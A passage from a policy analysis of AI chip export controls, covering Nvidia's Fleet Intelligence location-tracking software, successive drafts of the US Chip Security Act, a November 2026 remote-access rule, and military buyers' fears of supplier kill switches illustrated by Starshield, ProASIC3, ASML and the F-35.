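Clipper best supports Reber's argument as a commercial precedent. Customers had other ways to encrypt their calls and did not want one to which the US government held the keys. Nvidia's foreign customers might likewise not want chips that Washington could stop, and Reber warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". A foreign government agency, the CAC, had just acted quickly in response to what was only a proposal.

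### The optional service of December 2025

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate where its chips were operating. Wccftech's *NVIDIA software service tracks GPU location* included a company statement that Nvidia had already demonstrated the software privately and was beginning to offer it to customers as an optional install.

Nvidia's announcement presented the software as a way for data centres to stay within energy budgets, find hot spots and detect failing parts, and did not mention smuggling. It called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed". It also repeated the August denial and added that Nvidia GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology". That wording does not cover the new service, which did its tracking in software.

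Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called the location feature a possible deterrent to smuggling. It could not have deterred much smuggling while it remained optional, since smugglers would not install it. Honest operators had other reasons to want the software. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026, under the name Fleet Intelligence, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

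### How Fleet Intelligence works

A customer first installs the software agent on each server that contains GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an administrator creates an enrolment token, a secret code with an expiry date, and uses it to register the server with Nvidia's cloud service. The server should appear on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.

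The agent then collects telemetry from the GPUs. In its source code notes, Nvidia (2026) says the agent also collects data on the server's processor, memory, disk and network use, but does not list the contents of a customer's files or models. The cloud service keeps the data it receives for 365 days unless the customer changes the period, so it could hold a year's record of when a laboratory was busy.

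The agent does not have to send anything to Nvidia. Nvidia's *Architecture* page shows remote export as optional, and the agent can keep its readings on the server or write them to local files. An operator who wants the dashboard or a report for an auditor has to send the readings to Nvidia.

In the next step, attestation, the agent sends the GPU's signed firmware measurements to a separate Nvidia service, which passes or fails the chip. Nvidia says these checks run daily or on demand.

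However, Fleet Intelligence performs this check only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H20 and H200, the chips at the centre of the dispute with China, belong to the earlier Hopper generation, for which the service collects telemetry but no attestation. For these chips, it therefore relies on software on the customer's own server to report accurately which GPUs are present.

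Nvidia has published much less about how it estimates location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the December 2025 version measured the communication delay between a GPU and Nvidia's servers. The result was about as accurate as locating an internet address, and Wccftech wrote that it indicated the country. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence still uses network delay.

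The service also holds location information that is separate from the estimate. Customers can group their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the operator can enter the zone's name when enrolling a server, and can later change or delete it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list location fields for both machines and zones, but do not explain how the service fills them. An inspector would need to know whether a stated location came from a measurement or from the customer.

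The operator sees all of this on a dashboard hosted by Nvidia and can download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature to show to others. Nvidia's *Reports* page recommends signed reports for audits and regulatory compliance, and anyone with Nvidia's public key can check one. A valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the location in it is correct.

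Under this design, a regulator gets a document from the customer but has no live view of the machines. Nvidia has a live view because it runs the cloud service. It also says it will gather anonymous fault data from all enrolled machines to help predict failures.

Nvidia says the agent cannot change a GPU's configuration. According to the documentation, the owner can stop the agent with an ordinary command, delete its credentials with another so that it sends nothing more, or use an offline mode that collects readings without a network. None of these steps turns off the GPU, but they leave signs in Nvidia's records because the service shows when each machine last made contact. If an operator sets the service to remove offline machines automatically, it also logs those removals.

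The agent is read-only because of how its code is currently written. Nvidia updates the software often and instructs customers to run it with administrator rights, which would let a later version do far more than take readings. Customers can examine the public source code of each version before installing it, but they cannot do the same with the chip's firmware.

### From option to requirement

In early November 2026, Nvidia began to attach conditions to official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify. A company that refused would lose a commercial status that it could perhaps do without.

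On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of the total, since about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong alone that month. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, so it evidently does not think the software is enough.

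As Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out, Nvidia did not say in its announcement when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. It also did not say whether BIS would receive data outside an audit. Auditors will have no attestation for Hopper chips if the requirement covers them, but limiting it to Blackwell and Vera Rubin would leave out every H200.

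In the same release, Nvidia announced a new team for "global intelligence" and national security, which gives Beijing stronger grounds for suspicion than the tool does. The team is staffed by people with government experience and will deal with the US intelligence community. Its stated job is to assess the security risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers. The release does not connect the team to Fleet Intelligence data, and a company under investigation for smuggling through its customers would have good reason to hire such people. But a foreign military buyer will notice that the company collecting data on overseas chips is also building closer ties with American intelligence agencies.

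The immediate pressure on Nvidia came from a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under US investigation for smuggling GPUs into China. The controversy involved Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and the undisclosed relationship between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive.

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by asking whether "supposedly American companies" could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. Both parties are demanding stricter control,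 so Nvidia is more likely to expand the requirement than to withdraw it.

### Whether the denial and the requirement are consistent

Fleet Intelligence does not contradict Nvidia's claim that its chips have no backdoors, because the tool is not secret. It does not support the claim either, because it shows only that Nvidia can build a location check openly, not whether the company has built anything in secret. One could argue that if Nvidia had a hidden tracker, it would not need a visible one, and US officials would not need Nvidia's customers to produce audit reports. This is a reasonable argument against hidden tracking in all of Nvidia's chips, but a weaker one against a hidden function reserved for wartime.

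Nvidia's claim that there is no kill switch also still holds. Fleet Intelligence's documentation describes no way for Nvidia to stop a GPU, and a neocloud that removes the agent still has working chips. This is an important difference from a licence-to-run. Nvidia now requires some buyers to run the agent, but it enforces this as a supplier, presumably by refusing new orders or support, and neither would halt a computation already in progress. Those buyers can remove the agent if they are willing to risk never buying from Nvidia again.

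Nvidia's position on consent has changed. Reber defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" as the acceptable alternative to hardware control, and the company used "optional" again in December 2025. Less than a year later, Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. This does not mean the earlier statements were false when Nvidia made them.

Nvidia could answer that these customers still consent, because they know the terms and can decline to buy. Businesses often accept unwelcome contract terms, and those terms aren't usually called backdoors. But consent means less when customers have few alternatives. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia had begun asking neoclouds for the names of their customers, and how much capacity each customer needed, before allocating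 any chips. Nvidia declined to comment on that report. Because demand still exceeds supply, a company that objects may lose its allocation to another buyer.

In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region" and burdening customers who had already passed background checks. But if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help get chips approved, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it". Installing the tool for that reason is much less voluntary than switching on a feature to find a lost phone.

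It would be even harder to call this consent if Nvidia applied the requirement to chips that neoclouds already own, which the announcement does not rule out. Neoclouds bought those chips when Nvidia was describing the software as optional, and Nvidia's only leverage over them would be their need for future supplies and support.

The neocloud's customers have even less say, because they are not party to its agreement with Nvidia. If a ministry or defence contractor rents GPUs abroad, the agent would record how heavily those machines were working. The tenant can ask the cloud company whether the agent is running, but may not be able to remove it. An armed force that owns its servers can leave the agent off them, because the requirement covers only neoclouds.

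For such a force, the change in policy may matter more than the tool. Reber ended his post by promising that backdoors, kill switches and spyware "never will be" part of how Nvidia builds trustworthy systems. He may well have meant it, but Nvidia went from optional to compulsory location software in less than a year, well within a chip's working life, under political pressure and without any new law requiring it.

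## The US case for checking where exported chips are

Much of the political pressure on Nvidia came from members of Congress who had been trying since May 2025 to require location checks by law. They argue that smugglers take large numbers of restricted chips to China, and that BIS knows too little about exported chips to stop the smuggling. They also say a reliable check would help American companies, because Washington could allow more sales to third countries if it could confirm that the chips stayed there.

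### Evidence of smuggling

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*, which cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. Any such estimate is rough because smugglers hide their sales, but criminal cases support the claim that the trade is large.

Some evidence of chip smuggling was already public when the campaign for a law began. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), prosecutors in Singapore had charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its AI systems with Nvidia chips that were illegal to sell to China. Bill Foster told Reuters that he knew of credible reports of large-scale smuggling, some of them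 still confidential. Nvidia had said it could not track its products after selling them.

The most important case came in March 2026, when US authorities indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported the following week that the indictment had given the chip security bill new urgency. If the charges are true, the problem extends well beyond small resellers, and BIS cannot assume that people at large American suppliers will police their own sales.

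The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. The alleged scheme is a good argument for checking the chips themselves, because a dummy server may fool an inspector who counts machines and reads labels, but it cannot produce the signed reply of a genuine GPU.

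The editorial also cites charges over a plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. The 600 items were probably servers, because more than $280,000 each is closer to the price of an eight-chip server than a single chip.

Supporters' main fear is military use. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said exporters needed confidence that chips would not end up "in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Foster told Reuters that the United States would at some point discover China's party or military using large arrays of chips to design weapons. This was a prediction, and the smuggling cases above do not show who ultimately used the hardware.

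### What BIS and exporters would gain

Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that once chips are overseas, BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting". He expected a location check to show only which country a chip was in. BIS could still use that to separate chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those that deserved an investigation. This sorting would help a small agency most, because it could send its few inspectors to the suspicious sites.

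The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would require BIS to add the equivalent of only ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Chip companies and their customers would therefore have to do nearly all of the checking.

The promise of wider sales is aimed mostly at chipmakers and friendly governments. Tom Cotton, the Republican sponsor of the Senate bill, argued in a statement from his office that the United States could keep expanding access to its technology without compromising its security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that if Washington cannot track chips, it must either block sales to whole regions where smugglers operate, which pushes those countries towards Chinese suppliers, or sell freely and accept the smuggling. With a location check, the group argues, Washington could approve honest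 buyers in those regions.

This is a reasonable argument, but the bill guarantees very little of the benefit. Its successive versions call for the Commerce Department to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms, but don't require it to loosen any. Drafts from the summer of 2025 also mentioned faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms, but the June 2026 version leaves this out. The Congressional Budget Office expected the government to refuse more export licences under the bill.

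### How the bill changed

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, with Foster among the original cosponsors. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as anything in software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and gave no examples.

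Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, proposed replacing the bill's whole text. It extended the deadline to a year and listed acceptable mechanisms, including a ping-based check, in which a trusted server times a chip's replies to work out the maximum distance between them. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, put nearly the same wording into a draft amendment to that year's defence bill. The amendment was still unfinished, with a margin note on one clause about what record the Commerce Department was supposed to keep.

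The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a supporter who wants a stricter law, quotes the bill's main provisions. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add a longer version to the next defence bill.

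| Version | Accepted mechanisms | Main deadlines after enactment | Reports to BIS | Defense Department's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Any mechanism that verifies location | 180 days for the requirement; one year for a study of further mechanisms | Licence holders report credible information about a wrong location, a different user or tampering | None in the House text; the Senate text makes it a partner in the later study |
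| July 2025 draft | Site audits, certification by a US-headquartered company, ping-based checks, or others that Commerce accepts | One year for the requirement; two years for the study | Same duty as in May 2025 | None by name |
| March 2026 committee text | Site audits, attestations, ping-based checks or others | One year for the requirement; two years for the study | Companies report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination | Commerce consults it on the main requirement |
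| June 2026 amendment | As in March, including combinations of mechanisms | 210 days for a first report; 270 days for proposed rules; one year for the requirement; two years for the study | Commerce may require the reports described in the March text | Commerce consults it on the first report, the requirement, the later studies and any waiver |

The biggest change is that an exporter might comply without any tracking function in the chip. Drafts from July 2025 on accept auditor visits or a company's formal assurance, if the Commerce Department agrees. The July draft requires chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms, where the May 2025 bill said "outfitted with". The June 2026 amendment would also let the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a trusted American cloud company might only have to certify its chips, while a new reseller might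 have to accept ping-based checks.

The later drafts also require less information. The 2025 versions required location verification, while the 2026 versions require reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". By default, that means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An exporter could meet the 2026 standard by showing that a chip is outside those countries, without revealing where it is.

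The 2025 texts required a licence holder to report only when it obtained credible information that something was wrong. The committee's text would broaden this duty to cover any failure to confirm that a chip was outside the forbidden destinations, after a reasonable time for repairs. A broken network connection or a secretive customer unplugging the machine could trigger a report. This would catch more smuggling but also raise more false alarms. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" such a duty, so the Commerce Department could leave it out.

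None of the proposals would give the Defense Department control of the checks. The Senate's May 2025 text comes closest, because it would require Commerce to coordinate with the Secretary of Defense on the later study. The June 2026 amendment would give the Pentagon a separate task, gathering intelligence on China. The Pentagon would have to report every year on how the Rocket Force, the PLA's missile branch, uses AI and exploits access to American and allied chips.

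All four versions allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory. Foreign military buyers would have good reason to object, because a central register of who holds which chips would reveal more than any single location check.

The bill that the CAC cited in July 2025 probably did not cover the H20. The House Rules Committee draft applied to the existing export-control categories for advanced AI chips. Nvidia had sold the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, which suggests that the chip fell outside those categories.

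### Whether the bill allows a remote disable

No version of the Chip Security Act requires a remote disable function. The May 2025 bill came closest. It ordered the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could easily mean slowing them down or stopping them. If the department judged a mechanism appropriate, it had to require that mechanism on exported chips within two years. The bill also called for a study of workload verification, or ways to check what a chip is computing.

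Beijing could therefore have made a stronger case. The CAC mentioned only the bill's demand for tracking, but the bill also called for a study that could lead, through a later regulation, to something close to a kill switch for smuggled chips. When the CAC raised the issue, the July draft had already removed both studies, but that draft was only 16 days old and the CAC may not have known about it.

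The July draft also added a clause about kill switches, which the June 2026 amendment keeps in slightly different words. The committee's March text very probably contains it too, since it falls between the two. In the June version, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working, or work differently, outside a permitted area.)

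The bill's clause on kill switches means that the Commerce Department cannot claim that Congress ordered it to require one, but it does not stop the department from choosing to require one under some other power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A prohibition would use wording such as "the Secretary may not require".

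The June 2026 amendment would require the Commerce Department to assess possible improvements within two years and then annually for three more. The assessment would cover methods to prevent tampering and "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" for preventing unauthorised use. A licence check at start-up would fit that description. The department could then require the improvements it judged appropriate, but would no longer have to.

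In practice, an official who tried to use this power to impose a kill switch would face serious objections. The bill tells the department to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks, and courts would probably read the kill-switch clause as a sign of Congress's intent. The amendment also requires public consultation, so the department would be unlikely to impose a new disabling function in secret. A cautious foreign buyer could still point out that Congress passed up several chances to write an explicit ban.

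In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that his planned legislation would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. He acknowledged that preventing start-up would be technically harder, but thought it was time to begin discussing it with chipmakers. The Chip Security Act included tracking and left start-up prevention to the later study.

In November 2026 Foster returned to the idea with the licence-check bill he plans for 2027. 快科技 reported that he expected strong political pressure in Congress for geographic checks after the recent controversy around Jensen Huang. Under his plan, a chip that turned up in China would not work, whereas every version of the Chip Security Act would let it keep running while investigators looked for whoever had sent it there.

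### The industry's objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American chipmakers' trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other technology associations argued that location checks needed to be validated at a global scale before any law required them, and that many data centres are not connected to outside networks. The Information Technology Industry Council warned that tracking requirements could make American chip companies less competitive.

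The claim that chip tracking was infeasible was always the weakest of these complaints. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google already tracked its own AI chips across its data centres for security, and independent experts told it that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives privately telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia had by then released software that estimated the locations of its customers' GPUs.

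The association's objection that location checks are "untested" is stronger. Google was tracking chips in its own buildings, where the operator had no reason to cheat. Export controls need a check that still works when the owner tries to cheat, across thousands of sites with networks of varying quality. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund mentions working prototypes on Nvidia's H100, but these do not prove that a check would work under those conditions. The Fund fairly replies that the industry cannot oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence of failure. A trial in a few countries would address both sides' concerns better than another general study. The June 2026 amendment would allow one because it lets the Commerce Department vary its requirements by region.

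The Fund answers the objection about disconnected data centres by pointing to audits and certification. These solve the legal problem but may not suit the customer. Certification requires a US-headquartered company, or another entity that Washington considers reliable, to keep continuous control of the chips, so a foreign defence ministry that owned its servers could not easily use it. The ministry might then have to let auditors into the server room, which many armed forces would find more intrusive than a timed message from outside.

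Certification also requires the US government to trust the exporters. That looks like a considerable risk after the Super Micro indictment, though the bill requires the certifying company to show that it controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Rehman sees a similar weakness in the audits. The bill calls for "periodic" visits, and a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move hardware in or out beforehand. She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

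On privacy, the Fund says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This describes the 2025 drafts better than the committee's text, which includes a duty to report failed checks. The Fund also omits the Commerce Department's power to keep a register and to verify a chip's location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". The Fund is right that the bill creates no live feed to the government, but its claim that the bill does not permit government surveillance is wrong unless "surveillance" is defined very narrowly.

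The industry's strongest objection is that a law requiring location checks would reduce foreign sales. The CAC cited the bill as a reason to distrust Nvidia's chips before any committee had approved it, and other governments could cite a law in the same way. Supporters reply that buyers will accept a check if it gets them chips they could not otherwise have. That is probably true in countries where the US would otherwise refuse a licence, but customers in countries that can already buy freely would take on a burden with no benefit.

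While American AI chips remain scarce, few buyers are likely to reject them over a location check. The risk of losing buyers would grow if Chinese or other foreign chips became good enough to replace them. Under the June 2026 amendment, which allows for this, the Commerce Department would have to compare foreign chips with American ones every year. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and other export powers had not solved the problem. Before granting a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

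### The annual defence act

Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. Congress almost always passes the act, so a smaller bill has a much better chance as part of it than on its own. The House approved its version of the act on 22 July 2026, according to *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had also approved a version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

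Newsroom America reported that in November senators were considering three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, for their version of the NDAA. This suggests that the House had passed its version without Huizenga's amendment. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave out measures that would harm the AI chip industry. On 18 November Rehman wrote that the NDAA was still under negotiation and that the final text was due in December.

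Even if the negotiators accept it, it will take effect slowly. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to require the basic mechanisms. Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment. Nvidia's own requirement for foreign neoclouds may therefore take effect well before any legal one.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

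A location check cannot show who is using a chip over the internet. A GPU in Malaysia would pass the check even if a company in Shanghai were training a model on it. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation, had sold such remote access to Chinese companies.

The Commerce Department's new licensing rule has been in force since 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical exports. BIS also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, an unusual admission because BIS normally writes export controls itself.

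The licence requirement applies once a data centre's service to Chinese-headquartered companies passes a threshold. Morrison Foerster puts this at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large customer among several small sites. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the original export.

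Operators that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered users. Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope location checks will allow more sales to third countries like these.

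The rule does not require a kill switch. Its enforcement depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers. A reseller that asks few questions can more easily claim ignorance, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary in another country. BIS will accept public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the main disputes to include the threshold and how data centres are added together.

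## Why military buyers fear control by a foreign supplier

American supporters of location checks want to catch smugglers. A foreign defence ministry that buys its chips lawfully has little to fear from that, but the government that approved the sale may one day oppose how the ministry uses them. The ministry's weapons and command systems have to work even when that government objects, since that may well be when the ministry needs them most.

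### Why a small risk can matter

Ordinary faults happen at random, so most fall on unimportant days, but someone who disables equipment on purpose can choose a critical one. Suppose a command system serves for 20 years, only ten days in that time are critical, and faults stop it for one day a year. On average, it would lose about 0.03 critical days to faults over its whole life. A 5 per cent chance that the supplier would shut it down for all ten critical days would add an average loss of half a day, about 18 times as much.

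These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 5 per cent, which nobody can measure. But the example shows why a defence ministry might worry about an event it considers unlikely. A deliberate shutdown could also stop every chip of one type at once. Armed forces keep spares in case of breakdowns, but spares would not help if the same command disabled them too.

The supplier has good reasons not to disable chips it has sold. A single shutdown would alarm all its other customers, and its exports might never recover. But a government at war over something it considered vital might still accept that loss.

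If the available substitutes are slower, a military that avoids foreign chips will have worse tools every day, including the days when it needs them most. The risk of supplier control is therefore a much stronger reason to keep foreign chips out of the few systems whose loss would be disastrous, or to give those systems a fallback, than to avoid foreign chips altogether.

### Ukraine's satellite links in October 2026

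The clearest recent example of a supplier restricting a military customer during a war comes from Ukraine. Its forces control many of their drones through Starshield, the military version of the American company SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service. According to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), terminals began losing their connection on the night of 13–14 October when they moved above a speed that most accounts put at 160 km/h. This hampered strikes on Russian forces and slowed the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones. Meduza's *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government* (2026) reported that, according to Ukrainian soldiers and officials, SpaceX had given no warning.

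For ten days the people involved gave conflicting accounts of who had made the decision. Elon Musk, who owns SpaceX, said the US military and ultimately the president decided any limits on Starshield. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction". *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cited sources who blamed someone in the White House. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the decision to Musk.

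On 24 October Ukraine's president said that the links were back to their earlier speeds. Musk then acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled the service, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*. "We simply enforced our terms", he said, as quoted in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026). He said the company had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes.

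The confusion was itself a serious problem, because Ukraine did not know whom to persuade. Its president appealed to Musk, who pointed to Washington. A buyer of AI chips could face the same problem, since the maker and its government might both be able to restrict the product, and each could blame the other.

The episode is weaker evidence about the chips themselves. SpaceX operates the satellites, so every message passes through equipment it controls. A chip in the buyer's own building can normally keep working without any contact with its maker, unless it needs a licence or contains a hidden function. An armed force that rents AI computing from a foreign cloud company is much closer to Ukraine's position, because the company could limit or end the service remotely.

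### Earlier cases

Discussions of military kill switches often return to a few older cases. The evidence for them varies widely.

| Case | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian radar, 2007 | Someone blinded the radar through a backdoor in its processors | Rumour |
| ProASIC3 chip, 2012 | The chip contains an undocumented way in, through which an attacker could disable it | Access shown; sabotage by the maker and remote use not shown |
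| ASML machines, 2024 | The maker can remotely disable chipmaking machines in Taiwan | Plausible |
| F-35 fighter, 2025 | The United States can disable allies' jets with a hidden switch | Rumour |
| F-35 fighter, 2025 | The United States can ground allies' jets by withholding support | Dependence shown; grounding plausible |

In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in north-eastern Syria, and a supposedly state-of-the-art Syrian radar failed to warn of them. Adee (2008) reported in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that bloggers soon blamed the radar's commercial processors, speculating that they contained a backdoor and that someone had sent a code to trigger it. Electronic jamming would explain the failure equally well and would not have required access to the radar's supply chain.

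Adee also reported an anonymous US defence contractor's claim that a European chipmaker had built a remote kill switch into its processors. French contractors had supposedly used the processors in military equipment so that France could disable it if it fell into hostile hands. The magazine could not confirm this, so it is a rumour too. It does suggest why a military buyer might want a kill switch, provided the buyer controlled it.

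The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits customers configure after buying it. The American company Actel, later part of Microsemi, launched it in 2005. In laboratory work reported in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) found an undocumented access function among the chip's test features. By analysing signals that leak from the chip while it works, they extracted the key that opened this function. An attacker with the key could switch off the chip's security, change its encryption keys or permanently damage it. The function was in the silicon, so no update could remove it from chips already in use.

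Microsemi replied that it had designed no feature for bypassing a customer's security. According to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said the function was an internal facility for factory testing. It said it disabled this facility in every chip it shipped, and that nobody could access it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. SecurityWeek asked what kind of device the researchers had tested if the facility was disabled in shipped chips.

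The researchers disputed this protection. They said in Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips, researchers disagree* that Microsemi had not told customers about a special fuse they had to program to protect the function fully. They also said their technique could recover a customer's passcode within hours. Skorobogatov wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed they had found the factory test interface.

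Both sides therefore agreed that the function existed, and engineers most likely put it there to test chips. Skorobogatov also rejected news reports that he had caught Chinese manufacturers planting a backdoor. He warned that the key could be used to attack millions of systems, but an attacker would normally need an electrical connection to a chip's test interface. The case is good evidence that a maker can leave a dangerous function in a military chip without clearly telling customers, but poor evidence that anyone can switch off such chips from another country.

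The Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, which its customer TSMC uses in Taiwan to produce most of the world's advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cited anonymous sources who said both companies could disable the machines after an invasion. According to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, two of the sources said the Dutch government had asked ASML about the threat, and the company had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely.

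Nobody has publicly demonstrated this ability, but it is technically plausible and the report of it is specific. If the report is true, a civilian supplier presented its power to disable a customer's most valuable equipment as a safeguard. TSMC apparently had its own plans and may well have agreed to the arrangement. Even so, a Chinese buyer of Western equipment would notice that officials in friendly governments welcomed such a power.

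### Control of the F-35 without a hidden switch

The F-35 is a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin, and 20 countries have joined its programme. In March 2025, shortly after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether Washington could switch off its allies' F-35s. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* traces the idea to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

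Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that the fighters could be disabled remotely, and Switzerland's defence department ruled it out. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two American allies had by then said publicly that they were reconsidering their future fighter needs.

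The denials came from the seller and from governments that had already chosen the jet, so none of them was neutral. But nobody has produced evidence of a kill switch. The defence news site TWZ argued in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* that the United States could get much the same result by ending its support.

Spare parts are the simplest way for a foreign supplier to control a buyer. Lockheed Martin keeps key technical data on the F-35 to itself, and much of the jet's critical electronics is in sealed boxes. Most buyers have to send those boxes to approved facilities because nobody in their own country knows how to repair them. The jet's stealth coating also needs special equipment.

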